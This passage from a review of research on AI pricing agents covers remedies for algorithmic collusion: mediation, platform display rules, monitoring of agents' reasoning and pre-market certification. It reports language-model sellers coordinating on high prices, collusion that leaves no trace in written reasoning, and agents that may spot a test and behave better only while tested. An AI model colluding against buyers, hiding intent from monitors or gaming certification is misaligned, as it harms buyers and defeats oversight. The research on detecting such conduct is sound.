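It is also unclear how much buyers gained. The monitoring program and the grades both measure specialisation and concentration, and the notices advised firms to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would lower its grade whether or not prices fell much. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but fines may explain part of this.

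The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices. Firms under enforced rules received new feedback in every round, while those under written rules read the same text each time. Testing notices without fines would be useful, because they would be much easier to introduce in a real market.

### Mediation among traders

Punishment did badly in a study of a different problem, how to protect honest traders from cheats. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter three goods. Each agent could make only one of the goods. Making a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either other good raised it by 3. Agents could cheat by taking the goods in a trade and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 agents that always cheated.

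With mediation, both sides of a trade could let a neutral program carry it out, so neither could cheat. The agents proposed and voted on the program's rules, and using it was free. The table gives the total benefit per honest agent for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Choosing new trading partners | 1,352 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions, adapted from *Institutional AI* | 1,288 |
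| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints | 852 |
| Agents paying to punish each other | 685 |

Mediation did 29% better than messages alone. Agents used mediation for 58% of their trades, and there was no cheating in the rest. Contracts did poorly because agents often refused or ignored them, which reduced trade by more than three quarters. When agents had to pay to punish cheats, most left the punishment to others.

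Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences mean little. In a later test, they replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents told to sabotage the market, and honest agents did 14% better. They suggest that the naive saboteurs had added useful trade, but chance might also explain the increase. If it does, mediation's 15% lead over choosing new partners could be chance too. The most effective sabotage reduced the honest agents' benefit by 13%.

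Mediation is not a remedy for price coordination, because a neutral program that makes promises binding would also help a cartel enforce its agreement. The vending-machine models' $2.15 price floor would have held if a mediator had enforced it.

### New sellers and visibility on a platform

The random third seller lowered prices the most in Garra's experiment, although it didn't try to undercut anyone. Some of the drop came from ordinary competition, since adding a third product lowers the competitive price itself. The index also makes the effect look larger than it was. With the third seller present, the competitive and monopoly prices are about 0.17 apart, compared with 0.45 before, so an index of −0.37 means prices were just 0.06 below the competitive level. To use this measure, an authority would also have to find or fund a seller whose prices didn't follow the others'.

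A marketplace can put downward pressure on prices without adding a seller, because it decides which products buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that reward price cuts with more exposure.

Suppose the marketplace shows only the cheaper lamp shop, and chooses at random if the prices are equal. Hiding one shop has the same effect as raising its price until nobody buys from it. The visible shop then sells 50 lamps, minus 5/3 of a lamp for every unit of its price. At a price of 20, it sells 16.7 lamps and earns 167. If both shops charge 20, each is visible half the time and earns 83 a round on average. A shop that charges slightly less is always visible and earns almost 167.

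The rule makes undercutting more tempting, but it also makes a price war more damaging to shops, because competition for the display now drives profits close to zero. The discount factor needed to sustain a price of 20 drops from 0.57 to 0.50. Impatient shops would charge much less under this rule, while patient ones could coordinate more easily. If the patient shops did coordinate, buyers would pay the same price and have fewer lamps to choose from.

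A rule that takes past behaviour into account can avoid this. Suppose a shop that cuts its price gets the display to itself for eight rounds, whatever its rival charges, as long as it doesn't raise its price again. If it cuts from 20 to 17, it earns 152 a round. At a discount factor of 0.9, those eight rounds are worth more than sharing the high price forever, even if the shop earns nothing afterwards, so the rival's punishment would come too late to deter the cut.

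Johnson and colleagues likewise concluded from simulations with pricing programs that a platform may have to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally. These rules kept the programs from taking turns and splitting the profits, and prices were low. In theory, such rules can work even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

*Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) has the marketplace learn its display rule by trial and error while sellers set prices using Q-learning. The rule turns each pair of prices into a ceiling and shows every seller at or below it, so buyers can see both products if both prices are low enough. But the marketplace doesn't know the sellers' costs, and a ceiling set too low could leave buyers with nothing to buy.

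A marketplace also needs a reason to want low prices. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) studied a platform whose own learning program decides which products to promote, and found that the program's effect on collusion depends on how the platform charges sellers. If the lamp marketplace collects 1 for each lamp sold, it earns 30 a round when the shops charge 15, but only 20 when they charge 20. If it takes a tenth of the shops' profits instead, it earns 15 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one.

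Visibility rewards don't yet seem to have been tested with language-model sellers. The closest test is *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), in which people and language models each chose a complete pricing rule before a game began. In the basic version of the game, Llama's rules led to lower prices than people's, but more advanced models charged significantly more, and GLM-5 with its reasoning mode on charged the most. Results from Q-learning sellers may therefore be too optimistic, especially because a language model can read a platform's terms and look for gaps in them.

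### Detecting coordination from prices and reasoning

An authority or marketplace could also step in after seeing signs of coordination. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that marketplaces watch for matching price increases and automatically suspend the sellers involved. This wouldn't require evidence that the sellers exchanged messages, but if an ordinary cost increase led all competing sellers to raise their prices, the marketplace could suspend them all and leave buyers with no one to buy from.

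Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a price, which may provide another source of evidence. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well this reasoning matched the models' behaviour, using nine models in two-seller markets and eight of the nine in three-seller markets. For the two-seller markets, they used another model to list the causal links each seller described, such as an effect of its rival's price on its own. They then looked for the same links in the record of prices, sales and profits, and scored the match from 0 to 1.

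A good match score didn't mean competitive prices, and across the nine models the score was not significantly related to the profit gain index. GPT-5 had the best score with two sellers, 0.94, and an index of 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.68 and had an index of 0.98.

A model that describes the market poorly can still state its intentions accurately. When the Claude models wrote that they meant to cooperate, they generally priced that way, so someone reading their reasoning could have spotted the coordination. But this check would miss some sellers, because the six open models never used cooperative language, and one of them, Mistral 7B, still kept profits slightly above the competitive level.

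Lee and Park's results support their conclusion that this kind of monitoring isn't enough by itself. Their subtitle makes the stronger claim that monitoring "cannot detect" collusion, which doesn't fit the Claude results very well. Their measure of intentions is also crude. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is above the rival's previous price, so two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral.

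*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* provides stronger evidence. As the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity, its behaviour moved from almost fully competitive to highly collusive. A language model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout. Six other models didn't track the change in behaviour either. Collusion might be easier to detect in the reasoning of sellers with unaltered internals, but the experiment shows that prices can change a great deal without a visible change in the reasoning.

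Auditors in finance have similar reasons to be cautious about a trading agent's own explanation. Ren and colleagues rank it as the weakest kind of evidence, below the agent's activity logs and well below outside records such as broker statements.

### Testing agents before they enter a market

If neither prices nor reasoning can show afterwards whether AI agents coordinated, authorities could require a test before the agents are used. EU financial rules already require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them.

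The certification paper proposes that AI agents pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. The test would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass it. Examiners would judge prices as well as profits, since sellers can overcharge badly and still earn low profits. They would also test each agent against a range of opponents, because mixed markets can behave differently from markets with identical sellers. The certificate would cover a fixed set of instructions and would lapse if the firm changed them or retrained the model.

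Keeping the instructions and the model unchanged isn't enough, though. Bichler and colleagues found that prices set by the same model stayed high or fell depending on what information its software gave it, and they argue that audits must cover what the software provides. Ren and colleagues point out that a supplier may also update a model without the firm's knowledge. The certified version might then no longer be setting prices.

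An agent might also recognise the test and behave better than usual. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emission limits only under test conditions. It suggests checking the agent's internal activity for signs that it has noticed the test, because its written reasoning may not show that it has.

Lee and Park suggest presenting an agent with hypothetical moves by its rivals to see how it responds. This could expose threats that never appear in ordinary trading because no agent undercuts the others. But it takes more computation, and agents may adapt once they detect the test. The responses may also be hard to interpret. In the dispute over Q-learning, the programs' prices fell and recovered after a forced price cut whether or not the programs were punishing it.

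### Matching measures to causes

Sanctions suit coordination that rests on punishment, because the sellers already respond to the consequences of their prices. If each lamp shop expects to pay a sanction of 20 a round while both charge the high price of 20, and a shop that undercuts pays nothing, the discount factor needed to sustain that price rises from 0.57 to 0.91. The sanction can be smaller than the gain of 25 from coordinating because the shops are already tempted to undercut. Wiping the agents' memories would help less, since they would have the same incentives and could soon coordinate again.

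Resetting agents' memories suits coordination that has become a habit. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping both agents' memories always ended their joint rule-breaking, while penalties often failed to. Neither measure suits models that set high prices from the start, such as the Gemini sellers that always opened at 3.00. A seller with an empty memory would open at that price again, so the firm would need to change the model or its instructions.

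All of these measures can also hinder useful cooperation. Sanctions can punish firms for specialising in what they do best. Suppose that, in the market used in *Institutional AI*, one firm makes a product for 40 and the other for 65. Even if they compete fully, the cheaper producer will have 89% of the sales. That puts concentration at 0.81, above the limit of 0.65, so the firms would have to produce less efficiently to regain good standing.

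Wiping an agent's memory also removes what it has learned about its customers and suppliers. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 priced less reliably without its notes, even when it had no rivals.

Blocking messages between agents would make explicit price agreements harder, but it would also stop agents from arranging a move to a better ordering system. Hiding rivals' prices from sellers may weaken coordination, but an honest shop then can't tell when it needs to cut its own price. Rewarding sellers with visibility can leave a shop hidden even though it charges the same as its rival, which disadvantages a newcomer that has had no chance to cut its price first.

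Certification would cost a small shop nearly as much as a large one. If that drives small shops out of the market, the remaining sellers may find it easier to coordinate.
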